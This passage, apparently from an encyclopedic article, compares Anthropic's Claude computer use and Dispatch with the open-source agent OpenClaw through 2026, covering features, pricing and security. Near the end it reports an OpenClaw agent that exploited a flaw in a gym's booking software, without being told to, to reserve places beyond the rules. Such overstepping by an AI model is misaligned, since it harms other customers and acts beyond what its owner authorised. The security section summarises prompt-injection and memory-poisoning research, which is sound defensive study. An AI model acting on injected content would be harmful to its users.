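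In the week of the release, Anthropic also introduced a different approach to permissions in Claude Code, called "auto mode". A classifier checks every tool call, allows the safe ones and blocks those that look destructive. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in the newsletter thezvi that auto mode was available only on the Team plan at first. Computer use was available only on Pro and Max, so no subscription included both.

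### The pitch deck

In one of Anthropic's launch demonstrations, a user who is running late asks Claude by phone to export a pitch deck as a PDF and attach it to the meeting invitation. Machine Herald (2026), citing 9to5Mac, reported that Claude did both while the user was away from the computer. HotHardware reported that Claude converted the PowerPoint file without help, but cautioned that a promotional video can't show how reliable the agent is. Neither account gives every step, but the way the two products work makes it fairly clear how each would do the job.

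Claude requires the Mac to be awake and the desktop app to be open. The Dispatch agent reads the user's message and writes a task for a Cowork session, and details can be lost in this step. Paweł Huryn, who tested Dispatch for several hours after its release, compared the step to the game of Telephone in a post that thezvi reproduces. The Dispatch agent hadn't read his file of standing instructions, so it filled the gaps with assumptions. The Cowork session did read the file, but it was working from an imprecise request. For example, if the file said that investors always get the short deck, the session might still be asked to find "the pitch deck" and export the long one.

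Next, Claude has to find the file. Huryn noted that the phone app had no file picker, so the user had to describe where the deck was. Fortune (2026) tried this kind of search in April and found that Claude could pick out one download among hundreds if given the right keywords. A folder with three files called "deck final" would be harder, and a user in a hurry is unlikely to type a careful description.

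Claude may be able to export the deck by running a conversion program in the virtual machine instead of using the screen, although the fonts or layout could change. If it opens PowerPoint instead, it first needs the user's approval for that app, and Dispatch sends the request to the phone. Anthropic's current rules give the user ten minutes to respond, so someone running for a train could easily miss the request and end up without the PDF. If the user approves, Claude opens the export menu, chooses PDF, picks a folder and saves the file, checking new screenshots as it goes.

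The last part carries the most risk. Claude can look up the meeting through a calendar connector, but if the connector can't attach a file, Claude has to open the calendar in Chrome or a desktop program, which would need another approval from the user. Claude could then choose the wrong meeting, or attach last month's deck to the right one, without the user having approved that specific click. The calendar service might then email the change to every guest.

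An OpenClaw owner would send the same request over WhatsApp. The Gateway checks the sender and passes the message to the model with the memory files, so no second agent has to rewrite the request. The model searches the disk with a command. It can then convert the deck with a command-line program or by controlling PowerPoint through AppleScript. Agent Fred's *Claude Can Use Your Computer Now. Here's What That Actually Means*, a post generated by an OpenClaw agent on its owner's Mac mini, describes using AppleScript to read Apple Mail and Apple Calendar. The post is promotional and gets some facts about Claude wrong, but OpenClaw's documentation supports its account of how OpenClaw works.

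This route is fast because the model handles short text instead of pictures. It can fail if the conversion program isn't installed. macOS may also show a permission request the first time a script controls another program, when no one is at the computer to approve it. To attach the file, the agent needs either a skill for the calendar service or OpenClaw's browser, which can upload files. The owner must already have logged in to the calendar in that browser.

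If the owner has turned command approvals off, OpenClaw could finish the job without asking anything. That suits someone who is late, but it removes any chance to notice that the agent has picked the wrong deck. OpenClaw can send files through its chat apps, so a cautious owner might ask to see the PDF in WhatsApp before the agent attaches it. Setting approvals to "always" would be less useful, because the owner would have to judge shell commands on a phone.

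HotHardware expected Claude to do these jobs as well as OpenClaw did, since OpenClaw often used the same model. That expectation is reasonable for understanding the request, but exporting and attaching the file depend much more on the harness and on which logins and permissions the user set up beforehand.

### How far the designs match

OpenClaw's March documentation lists tools for running commands, editing files, searching the web, controlling a browser, sending messages and scheduling jobs. None of them moves the mouse or types on the desktop. The agent can record the screen of a paired device, but it has no tool for clicking on that screen. When Willison asked a running OpenClaw agent to list its tools, the list also began with tools for files and shell commands.

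OpenClaw clicks on things inside web pages by using a text outline of the page, in which its browser tool gives each button, link and field a reference. To press "Save", the model might specify item 12, whereas Claude's computer use would specify a point in pixels. An error in scaling the screenshot therefore can't make these clicks miss. According to OpenClaw's documentation, the agent should work from the outline and take a screenshot only when it needs to confirm something visually.

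OpenClaw normally worked without mouse control, as its March tool list shows, but an owner could add it. Plugins can register new tools, and a skill can teach the agent to use any command-line program, including one that moves the cursor. Desktop computer use is still the part of Claude that works least like OpenClaw, although reporters called it Anthropic's answer to OpenClaw.

Willison had identified closer resemblances a month earlier, in a 25 February review of Remote Control, a feature for steering a Claude Code session from another device. He wrote that controlling a personal machine from a phone was one of OpenClaw's big selling points. He called scheduling "the other killer feature of the Claw category" and said Claude Code had no documented way to schedule work. Later that day he posted a correction, because Anthropic had just announced scheduled tasks for Cowork.

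The dates help to separate what Anthropic could have borrowed from what it already had:

| Feature | OpenClaw | Anthropic | Could Anthropic have borrowed it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders through chat apps | November 2025 | Channels, March 2026 | Yes |
| Orders from a phone to the user's own computer | November 2025 to January 2026 | Remote Control, February 2026; Dispatch, March 2026 | Yes |
| Scheduled work | By February 2026 | Chrome extension, November 2025 | Not the basic idea |
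| Skills | After October 2025 | October 2025 | No |
| Screen control | No built-in tool in March 2026 | Developer release, October 2024 | No |

Channels is the best candidate for a feature influenced by OpenClaw. Both use a pairing code, but that is weak evidence because televisions and wireless headphones have used such codes for years. Channels' support for Telegram and Discord is stronger evidence, since Anthropic already had its own phone app and did not need to support them. Doing so makes most sense if programmers had come to like working through messaging apps, a practice OpenClaw had done more than any other product to popularise.

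Dispatch's single continuous conversation also resembles an OpenClaw owner's ongoing chat with the agent. Anthropic may have taken this from OpenClaw, but the two teams could easily have arrived at it separately, since anyone would expect the same from a contact on their phone. Jones linked Dispatch, not screen control, to OpenClaw, and wrote that it turned Claude into "a fairly competent AI assistant".

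Scheduling dates back to cron in the 1970s, and Anthropic's Chrome extension had it when OpenClaw was still only a WhatsApp relay. OpenClaw's own contribution was the heartbeat, one of its most distinctive features. Anthropic's March products had no direct equivalent, which is some evidence that Anthropic was not copying OpenClaw feature by feature.

OpenClaw's skills have the same form as Anthropic's, according to the online guide Agentic AI. Anthropic's skills are a month older than OpenClaw itself, so any borrowing here was by OpenClaw, not Anthropic. OpenClaw adopted a method that Anthropic's engineers had developed.

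### Measured attack rates

Several research groups attacked OpenClaw under controlled conditions in the spring of 2026. The April paper *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) has the most straightforward results. The researchers ran more than 1,200 rounds of attacks on OpenClaw and five derivative products. The attacks ranged from gathering basic system information to stealing data and gaining lasting access.

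| Product | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| MaxClaw | 16.02% |
| OpenClaw | 19.42% |
| ArkClaw | 29.61% |
| KimiClaw | 40.78% |
| AutoClaw | 49.51% |
| QClaw | 54.85% |

All six percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 206, which suggests 206 tests for each and 1,236 in total. If so, 40 attacks succeeded against OpenClaw, 33 against MaxClaw and 113 against QClaw. The difference between OpenClaw and MaxClaw could easily be chance, but the gap between those two and QClaw is too large for that. Success rates therefore differed by a factor of three among products with much the same origin, which suggests that a product's settings and choice of model matter a great deal.

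The overall rate also combines attacks that differ widely in seriousness. Early steps such as exploring the system succeeded between 50% and 100% of the time for most combinations of product and attack. Attempts to gain more privileges, send data out or destroy it succeeded less often. A study with a larger share of exploratory attacks would have found a higher overall rate for the same software.

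*Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) cites an audit of the agent's trajectory (the sequence of steps it took) in which OpenClaw achieved only 57% robustness against prompt injection. If robustness is the share of attacks that the agent resisted, then 43% succeeded, more than twice the rate in the April study. The two results don't necessarily conflict, since the audit figure is for prompt injection alone and the April figure covers many kinds of attack.

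Researchers also disagree about what counts as a success. *LivePI* (2026) tested OpenClaw on a rented server set up like a real installation, because earlier tests had mostly used simulated tools. It scores each run as

success = A × M

where A is 1 if the attacker's text changed what the agent planned, did or answered, and M is 1 if the attacker's goal was achieved. An agent that starts to obey and then stops scores zero. So does one that does something harmful for unrelated reasons.

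*Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) splits the attack into two phases. In the first, the researchers measure how often the agent accepts planted content, for instance by writing it to a memory file. In the second, they measure how often it later acts on that content. For some attacks they put the content in place themselves before the second phase, so that they could study it separately. An attacker starting from outside has to succeed in both, so the chance of harm is

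P(harm) = P(accept) × P(act, once accepted)

If an agent accepted half of the false memories an attacker planted and acted on 80% of those it accepted, the attacker would succeed 40% of the time. Quoting only the 80% would make the success rate look twice as high. Under the *LivePI* rule, a false memory that the agent accepted but never acted on would count as a failed attack, although it might still cause harm later.

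Older tests of other agents show that OpenClaw's weakness is a general one. The same survey that cites the 57% figure reports that GPT-4 agents followed injected instructions in 24% of cases in the InjecAgent benchmark, and in 47% when the attack was stronger. In another benchmark, AgentDojo, the most effective attack succeeded 53.1% of the time. Leading models completed fewer than 66% of AgentDojo's tasks correctly even without an attack. This complicates any comparison, because an unreliable agent can look secure by failing to carry out the attacker's task.

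There is no matching number for Claude's computer use. Neither Anthropic's launch announcement nor its help page gives an attack success rate. A rate for a Claude model alone would only partly help the comparison, because OpenClaw often ran on Claude too. When both products used the same Claude model, they would share its resistance to injected text, and any difference would come from the harness, the permissions and the scan. A fair test would give both products the same model, tasks and attacks, with each on its default settings.

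Defences with no published test against a determined attacker warrant caution. According to the same survey, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind jointly examined 12 recently proposed defences, and attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Anthropic's scan may do better, but its description alone isn't evidence of that. A scan for suspicious text could also miss attacks that don't rely on text, such as those in *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* (2026) that alter the computer's configuration so that an ordinary command has a harmful effect.

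Even the OpenClaw figures are hard to apply from one month to the next. Verified Skill counts more than 40 security fixes in a single February version and more in March. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026), a May survey, found that most studies examined a single attack or component and few looked at the agent as a whole.

The two products' designs are a better guide than the numbers to how much damage a successful attack could cause. Without a sandbox, an attack on OpenClaw could reach anything the owner's account can. Cowork's virtual machine would usually confine the damage to shared folders, but an attacker could use screen control to do anything the approved apps can do. OpenClaw Playbook's *OpenClaw Security* reports that OpenClaw's own threat model rated the remaining risk as high for injected web content and critical for crafted messages.

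Dispatch also avoided a common OpenClaw security problem, because it had no gateway for users to leave open. SecurityScorecard found more than 135,000 OpenClaw installations exposed to the internet, with access keys and login credentials leaking from them, according to Harvard's D3 Institute. But thezvi warned that Dispatch sends permission requests to the same phone used to give it instructions, so anyone who gains control of the phone can approve their own requests.

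Claude's default setup was probably safer than OpenClaw's for someone who wouldn't change the settings. How much safer, nobody had measured.

### "OpenClaw for grown-ups"

People who had tried both products supported Gael Breton's description of Dispatch as "OpenClaw for grown-ups". Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who writes about AI, said Dispatch "covers 90% of what I was trying to use OpenClaw for" and was "far less likely to upload my entire drive to a malware site". The policy writer Dean W. Ball described Dispatch with computer use as OpenClaw without its "insanely perilous" security implications. Mowshowitz, who quoted Mollick and Ball in thezvi, put Claude "a lot lower on the insanity scale", but still advised against letting any agent operate freely on a computer with a logged-in browser and email.

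These are impressions from the first days of a new product. Mollick's 90% refers to what he wanted from OpenClaw, and he didn't say what the other 10% was. It could include heartbeats, WhatsApp and the freedom to use another model. Breton's phrase fits Dispatch better than it fits the 23 March release, which wasn't available on business plans.

The best argument on the other side is that OpenClaw's owner can take its memory files to another agent, even if the project closes down, whereas Anthropic holds what Dispatch has learned. *Claude Dispatch Deep Dive* (2026) points out that both products improve as they learn how their user works, for example what tone to take with clients or what the team decided last week. It argues that a slightly weaker model with this knowledge is often more useful than a stronger one without it. Someone who leaves Dispatch would therefore lose more the longer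 they had used it.

The essay includes no measurements to support its claim about weaker models, but its point about ownership doesn't depend on that claim. Anthropic now lets Dispatch users view, edit and delete what Claude remembers, but this doesn't let them run the same assistant on another company's model.

Outsiders can also inspect OpenClaw's safeguards because its code is open, and researchers studying attacks in 2026 could examine its memory files and settings directly. Nobody outside the company could check Anthropic's activation scan in the same way. But an individual owner benefits from open code only if someone competent reads it and the owner installs the fixes. The office worker Rieseberg had in mind when his team built Cowork would have to rely on strangers on GitHub instead of on Anthropic. A programmer with the patience to run OpenClaw in a sandbox on a spare Mac mini had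 good reasons to prefer it.

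## April to December 2026: the billing dispute and later versions

On Friday 3 April, eleven days after the Mac release, Anthropic extended computer use to Pro and Max subscribers on Windows. According to Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed*, Boris Cherny announced on X late the same day that Claude subscriptions would stop covering OpenClaw and similar tools. Until then, OpenClaw users could connect their agent to a Claude subscription, and a flat monthly fee covered everything it did.

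### The cutoff of 4 April

The change took effect on 4 April. Anthropic's email to customers, copied in the Hacker News thread *Anthropic to limit Using third-party harnesses with Claude subscriptions*, gives the time as "April 4 at 12pm PT". The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026) and TechRadar's *Bad news Claude users* (2026) give the same date, but The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers* (2026) gives noon Pacific time on 5 April. Time zones can't explain the later date, because noon in California is still the same day in Europe (8 p.m. in Britain).

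Subscribers therefore had less than a day's public notice. An analyst at the research firm Forrester, who had his own OpenClaw agent, got the email on a Saturday morning. He wrote in *OpenClaw Is Dead* that it was not unexpected.

OpenClaw could still use Claude, but its owner had to pay separately, either through a pay-as-you-go option called "extra usage" or with a developer's key at Anthropic's standard rates. The subscription still covered Claude Code and Cowork. Anthropic enforced the rule on OpenClaw first and said it would extend it to all third-party harnesses. To soften the change, it offered a one-time credit equal to a month's subscription, up to 30% off prepaid usage, and refunds on request. The Next Web said the rule applied to Pro and Max subscribers, but the person who posted the email was on a Team plan.

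### A flat fee and an agent that runs all day

A company can charge a flat fee if most subscribers use much less than their plan allows. People who type questions into a chat window stop to read the answers and to sleep, but an OpenClaw agent's heartbeats continue through the night.

The Forrester analyst put his own agent's costs at $25 to $50 a day. He called himself a demanding user and listed coding, document review, reorganising files and summarising large archives among its jobs. For comparison, heise's *Anthropic is removing OpenClaw from its Claude subscriptions* cites Anthropic's estimate that a professional developer on a team using Claude Code costs an average of $6 a day, with 90% of developers below $12. The Next Web gives a far higher figure, $1,000 to $5,000, for an agent that works autonomously for a full day. Over 30 days, these amounts compare with the $200 Max plan as follows:

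| User | Per day | Per 30 days | Multiple of the $200 plan | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average Claude Code developer | $6 | $180 | 0.9 | heise |
| Forrester analyst, low estimate | $25 | $750 | 3.75 | Forrester |
| Forrester analyst, high estimate | $50 | $1,500 | 7.5 | Forrester |
| Agent working all day, low estimate | $1,000 | $30,000 | 150 | The Next Web |
| Agent working all day, high estimate | $5,000 | $150,000 | 750 | The Next Web |

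The $200 plan costs $6.67 a day, which is about the cost of the average developer's daily usage. A developer who doesn't work weekends would use less than the plan's price over a month. The analyst's agent used four to eight times as much as the plan's price would have bought.

The Next Web's daily cost figures can't be typical. Its low estimate is $1,000 a day, which buys about 333 million input tokens at Claude Sonnet 4.6's price of $3 per million. That is roughly 70 times what OpenClaw's heartbeats use in a day, even when each one includes the full conversation history. The same article reports that some users expected to pay 10 to 50 times as much as before. Fifty times $200 a month is $10,000, or about $333 a day, which is a third of the low estimate.

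These figures show that Anthropic was charging some subscribers $200 for usage that it would have sold to a developer for $750 or more. The agents' cost to Anthropic can't be worked out from them, since its prices for developers presumably include a profit.

The analyst switched his agent to the Chinese model Kimi 2.5 through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. This cut the cost to about a twentieth, between $1.25 and $2.50 a day. He kept his Claude Max subscription for serious coding, but thought a lightweight personal assistant didn't need Anthropic's better models. In the short term this was good for Anthropic, which kept the subscription and no longer had to run the agent, but it also showed how easily an OpenClaw owner could replace Claude.

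### Steinberger's accusation

Steinberger thought Anthropic had another motive. "First they copy some popular features into their closed harness," he wrote, "then they lock out open source." He also said, "Funny how timings match up." He and the investor Dave Morin had tried to talk Anthropic out of the change and, by their account, got only a week's delay. If so, Anthropic had originally planned to cut off OpenClaw around 28 March, five days after releasing computer use.

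Cherny attributed the cutoff to limited capacity. He wrote that Anthropic's subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools" and that the company was giving priority to customers who used its own products or paid developer prices. Other evidence supports this explanation. Axios reported that Anthropic had already tightened its usage limits, including caps on five-hour sessions at peak times. Cherny also wrote improvements for OpenClaw, which appeared in its next release. They improved caching, in which the provider reuses work it has already done on repeated text, and so lowered the bill for owners who now paid by the token. He would have had little reason to do this if he were trying to get rid of OpenClaw. Steinberger, who called the cutoff "sad for the ecosystem", credited Cherny with reducing its impact.

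But Anthropic's rule depended on who had made the harness, regardless of how much each subscriber used. An owner who sent OpenClaw two messages a day lost coverage, while a programmer who ran Claude Code all day kept it. Anthropic could have dealt with heavy use directly by lowering the limits for everyone or charging the heaviest users more. It had a commercial reason for its rule as well as limited capacity, because the rule helped its own products. Cherny said openly that customers of those products came first.

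The charge that Anthropic copied OpenClaw is plausible for Channels and Dispatch, but not for skills or screen control, which Anthropic had first. A CNET report reproduced in APH Networks' *Anthropic Reins In Subscribers' Unlimited AI Use for OpenClaw* said Claude had just gained some of what made OpenClaw popular, but its example was computer use, which Anthropic had before OpenClaw.

Anyone could still run OpenClaw on Claude by paying more, so "lock out" is an exaggeration. But the difference may not have mattered much to a hobbyist facing a bill of $750 a month. Heise expected the change to affect mainly private users.

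When Anthropic raised the price of using OpenClaw with Claude, it already had products of its own to offer the people affected. The timing doesn't show that Anthropic built them for that purpose. Cowork was on sale in January, and agents running day and night would have strained Anthropic's computers whether or not Dispatch existed. The Next Web noted that the cutoff also came within weeks of Steinberger's move to OpenAI. That gave Anthropic another possible motive, but no one has produced a document or statement from inside the company that shows which motives led to the decision.

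### Suspension and partial reversal

On 10 April Anthropic suspended Steinberger's Claude account. *Anthropic Temporarily Bans OpenClaw Creator From Accessing Claude* (Speak, 2026) reports that the notice cited "suspicious activity" and that Steinberger regained access within hours, after his post about the suspension drew attention. In the post he warned that it would be "harder in the future to ensure OpenClaw still works" with Anthropic's models.

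People asked why an OpenAI employee was using Claude. He answered that he used it only for testing, to make sure OpenClaw updates didn't break the agent for Claude users, according to the blogger Manton Reece.

An Anthropic engineer replied to Steinberger that the company had never banned anyone for using OpenClaw, and offered to help. Tiny Core Studios wrote in *Anthropic Banned OpenClaw's Creator From Claude. Then Reinstate Him* (2026) that the timing made the suspension look like more than a clerical error. But an automated check could easily mistake an agent developer's repeated test runs for abuse, and deliberately banning Anthropic's best-known critic in the project, then lifting the ban the same morning, would have brought the company bad publicity and no benefit.

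In May Anthropic partly reversed the cutoff. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* reported that paid plans would again support outside agent tools, but with a separate monthly credit. The April credit had been a one-time payment to ease the change.

The separate credit limits what an OpenClaw agent can cost Anthropic. An agent that works through the night uses up that credit, not the subscriber's allowance for Claude Code and Cowork. This fits Cherny's explanation better than a wish to keep OpenClaw out. It would also make sense if Anthropic was worried about losing customers to OpenAI, which was courting them. Sam Altman offered new business customers two months of free use of Codex, OpenAI's agent for programmers.

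Many subscribers disliked the new terms. When Noah Zweben, a product manager for Claude Code, explained them on X, critics accused Anthropic of "gaslighting" and some said they were switching to Codex. Axios thought every AI company would eventually have to stop offering unlimited use. In April, The Decoder had similarly questioned whether OpenAI could keep its prices if it faced a similar surge in agent use. Steinberger said, "We're working on it."

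### OpenClaw learns to use the mouse

In March OpenClaw had no built-in tool for clicking on the desktop, but it gained several ways to do so over the following months. Realvco's *OpenClaw Release Notes*, an unofficial list, dates support for Codex's computer use to 27 April. By May OpenClaw described three routes to desktop control, one of them through Peekaboo, a command-line program for automating a Mac.

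By July OpenClaw also had a built-in tool called "computer". It uses the same loop of screenshots and clicks as Claude, and OpenClaw's documentation states that its list of actions "follows the core Anthropic computer-use actions". This is the best-documented resemblance between the two products. It had a practical reason, since a harness is likely to get better results when it uses commands the model already knows.

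The tool works only on a Mac and is off by default. Before the agent can press "Export" in an old accounting program, for example, the owner has to allow computer control in OpenClaw's Mac app, grant the same two macOS permissions that Claude needs, approve the new ability on the Gateway and add the tool to the agent's list. The owner then sends the command "/phone arm computer 30m", which gives the agent control for 30 minutes.

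Each screenshot the agent takes comes with an identifier, which the agent must repeat along with the coordinates when it asks for a click. If someone has unplugged the monitor since the screenshot, OpenClaw refuses the click instead of sending it to whatever screen is now in that position. The check doesn't detect changes in what the screen shows, so if a dialogue box appears after the screenshot, the agent may click a button that wasn't in the image.

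OpenClaw types text one character at a time, so an owner who cancels mid-message can stop the rest from appearing. But only the model sees the screenshots unless the owner asks for them, so someone giving orders over WhatsApp may not know that anything needs cancelling.

Claude asks for access to one app at a time. OpenClaw's permission covers the whole desktop until it expires, and OpenClaw doesn't ask for confirmation of individual actions during that time. An owner can also make the permission permanent. Access to the whole desktop is simpler for a job involving several programs, but riskier, because a prompt injection in one window can lead to clicks in any other.

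### OpenClaw 2.0

OpenClaw moved to a nonprofit foundation in July, as Steinberger had said it would. On 30 August the project released version 2026.8.1 under the name OpenClaw 2.0. In its announcement, the project counted 933 contributors, 569 of them new, and more than 16,000 pull requests (proposed changes to the code), about half of all it had ever merged. The release took nearly seven weeks, whereas the project had previously put out 106 releases in 230 days, about one every two days.

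The developers started with installation, which had kept many people away in the spring. The new setup looks for whatever the owner already has, such as a ChatGPT or Claude subscription, a developer's key or a model on the computer's own disk. It checks that the chosen model can answer before saving it. The owner can then finish the setup by talking to the agent. Newcomers can do this in a rebuilt browser app without first connecting a chat service.

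The largest addition was shared sessions, which let several people work with the same agent without losing its existing context. An administrator decides whether each person can read, suggest, draft or participate fully. In a post quoted by InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents*, Steinberger wrote that "local harnesses feel like relics of the past now" and said the project's developers had moved from agents on their own machines to a shared one with context on everyone's work.

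These sharing controls don't protect colleagues from each other. Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* reported the developers' warning that the controls are not a security boundary, so a team should share an agent only with people it would trust with the agent's access. The same article criticised the incognito mode as less private than its name suggests. It keeps the conversation out of OpenClaw's usual transcript and memory files, but the model's provider still receives every message, and whoever runs the Gateway can watch. The browser app also stores part of the transcript unencrypted to start faster, which is a risk on a shared computer.

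The installer now also stops if it would expose OpenClaw to a network without a password or other authentication. Many of the open installations that researchers had found lacked this protection. TechSpot also reported that passwords and keys are masked when entered, so that they never reach the model, and that approvals expire when a scheduled job starts behaving differently. Sandboxing remained off by default.

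TechSpot described the case of an Australian man who asked his OpenClaw agent to book a morning gym class. The agent found a flaw in the gym's booking software that let it reserve places months further ahead than the rules allowed, and it used the flaw to jump the queue without being told to. A sandbox wouldn't have helped, because the agent did the damage on the gym's system, through the kind of access it needed to book the class.

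Some users upgraded to the new version smoothly, while others lost automations or found that the Gateway no longer worked. OpenClaw had moved its conversation history into a database, which made it hard to return to an older version, and the project advised owners to make a backup before upgrading. OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* (2026), an October release, added full backups.

### Claude's computer use in late 2026

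Anthropic's help page of 9 November describes computer use as a beta for the Pro, Max and Ultra plans on Mac and Windows. The Claude Code documentation still calls it a research preview, as Digital Matters' *Claude Computer Use* (2026) notes. Since 1 October, computer use has required macOS 14 or later.

The most useful change since March is that Claude can work on macOS 15 or later without taking over the user's pointer and keyboard. It works in background windows and generally waits while the user is typing. If a task needs the full screen, Claude asks before taking over for the first time in a session. Anthropic has achieved much of what Rieseberg had wanted from a second cursor.

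Anthropic describes this background mode only for the Mac. On 13 October it fixed a background-mode bug that took over the user's keyboard when a drop-down menu opened, and two days later it fixed another that could type text twice into a busy web page. Background work makes the stop button less useful, because a user writing a letter in one window is unlikely to see Claude choose the wrong file in another. Users who prefer to watch can switch to "Full control", which lets Claude take over the screen as before.

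The safeguards have mostly not changed since the March release, and screen control still runs without a sandbox. In its current safety guide, Anthropic divides Claude's tools into those that read and those that write, and advises users to consider what each kind can access. Taking a screenshot counts as reading, but approving an app usually allows both reading and writing, since Claude can click on whatever it sees in the app.

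Anthropic moved most of Claude's other work off the user's computer on 6 October, according to Digital Matters. Anthropic's *Get started with Cowork* says that Cowork now runs code and commands in an isolated environment on Anthropic's servers and uses the desktop app to reach local files or the user's browser. A report that needs only connectors can therefore continue after the user shuts the laptop, but a task that needs the screen still can't.

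This was a considerable change from March, when Rieseberg argued for using the local computer against engineers who wanted to put everything in the cloud. His objection about logins still applies to programs and websites without a connector, which may be why screen control stayed on the user's machine. Within about six weeks, OpenClaw's developers and Anthropic had both given shared or remote servers a larger role in products that became popular by running on personal computers.

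### Microsoft's Autopilot and OpenClaw's usage

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, compared OpenClaw to a virus in February, but by September his company was building on it. ClawBeat's *Satya Nadella on Microsoft's agent bet and AI’s trust problem* (2026), a summary of an interview with him, reported that Microsoft's new agent, Autopilot, used the OpenClaw framework and would work on a user's behalf. This is good evidence that OpenClaw's influence had spread beyond the people who installed it themselves. ClawBeat, which follows OpenClaw news, took it as proof that the software was robust enough for large companies, but that goes too far because Microsoft can rewrite any part it considers unsafe.

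OpenClaw's usage figures are much less impressive than its reputation. The Next Web reported an estimate of more than 135,000 running installations at the time of the April cutoff. SecurityScorecard had earlier found the same number exposed to the internet, so the estimate may count only exposed installations and omit those set up safely. But even ten times that number would be 1.35 million, while ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users. If Huang's "next ChatGPT" prediction is read as being about OpenClaw alone, it had not come close to being true by April.

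Interest in OpenClaw seems to have fallen after that. TechSpot wrote in August that the hype had declined because rivals had "absorbed the blueprint", and named Claude Cowork, ChatGPT Work and Microsoft's Scout. The people who stayed mostly used OpenClaw for narrow jobs, such as watching an inbox and sending a Telegram message when something important arrived. In the most popular Hacker News comment on version 2.0, a user asked who was still using it. Forum posts are a poor measure of usage, though, and 569 new contributors show that programmers were still interested.

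Huang's prediction looks more accurate if he meant agents in general. Techzine's *Will OpenClaw regain relevance with the 2.0 release?* called OpenClaw's functions "ubiquitous" by August, when people could get them from companies whose apps they already used. Nvidia could also sell chips for those companies' agents.
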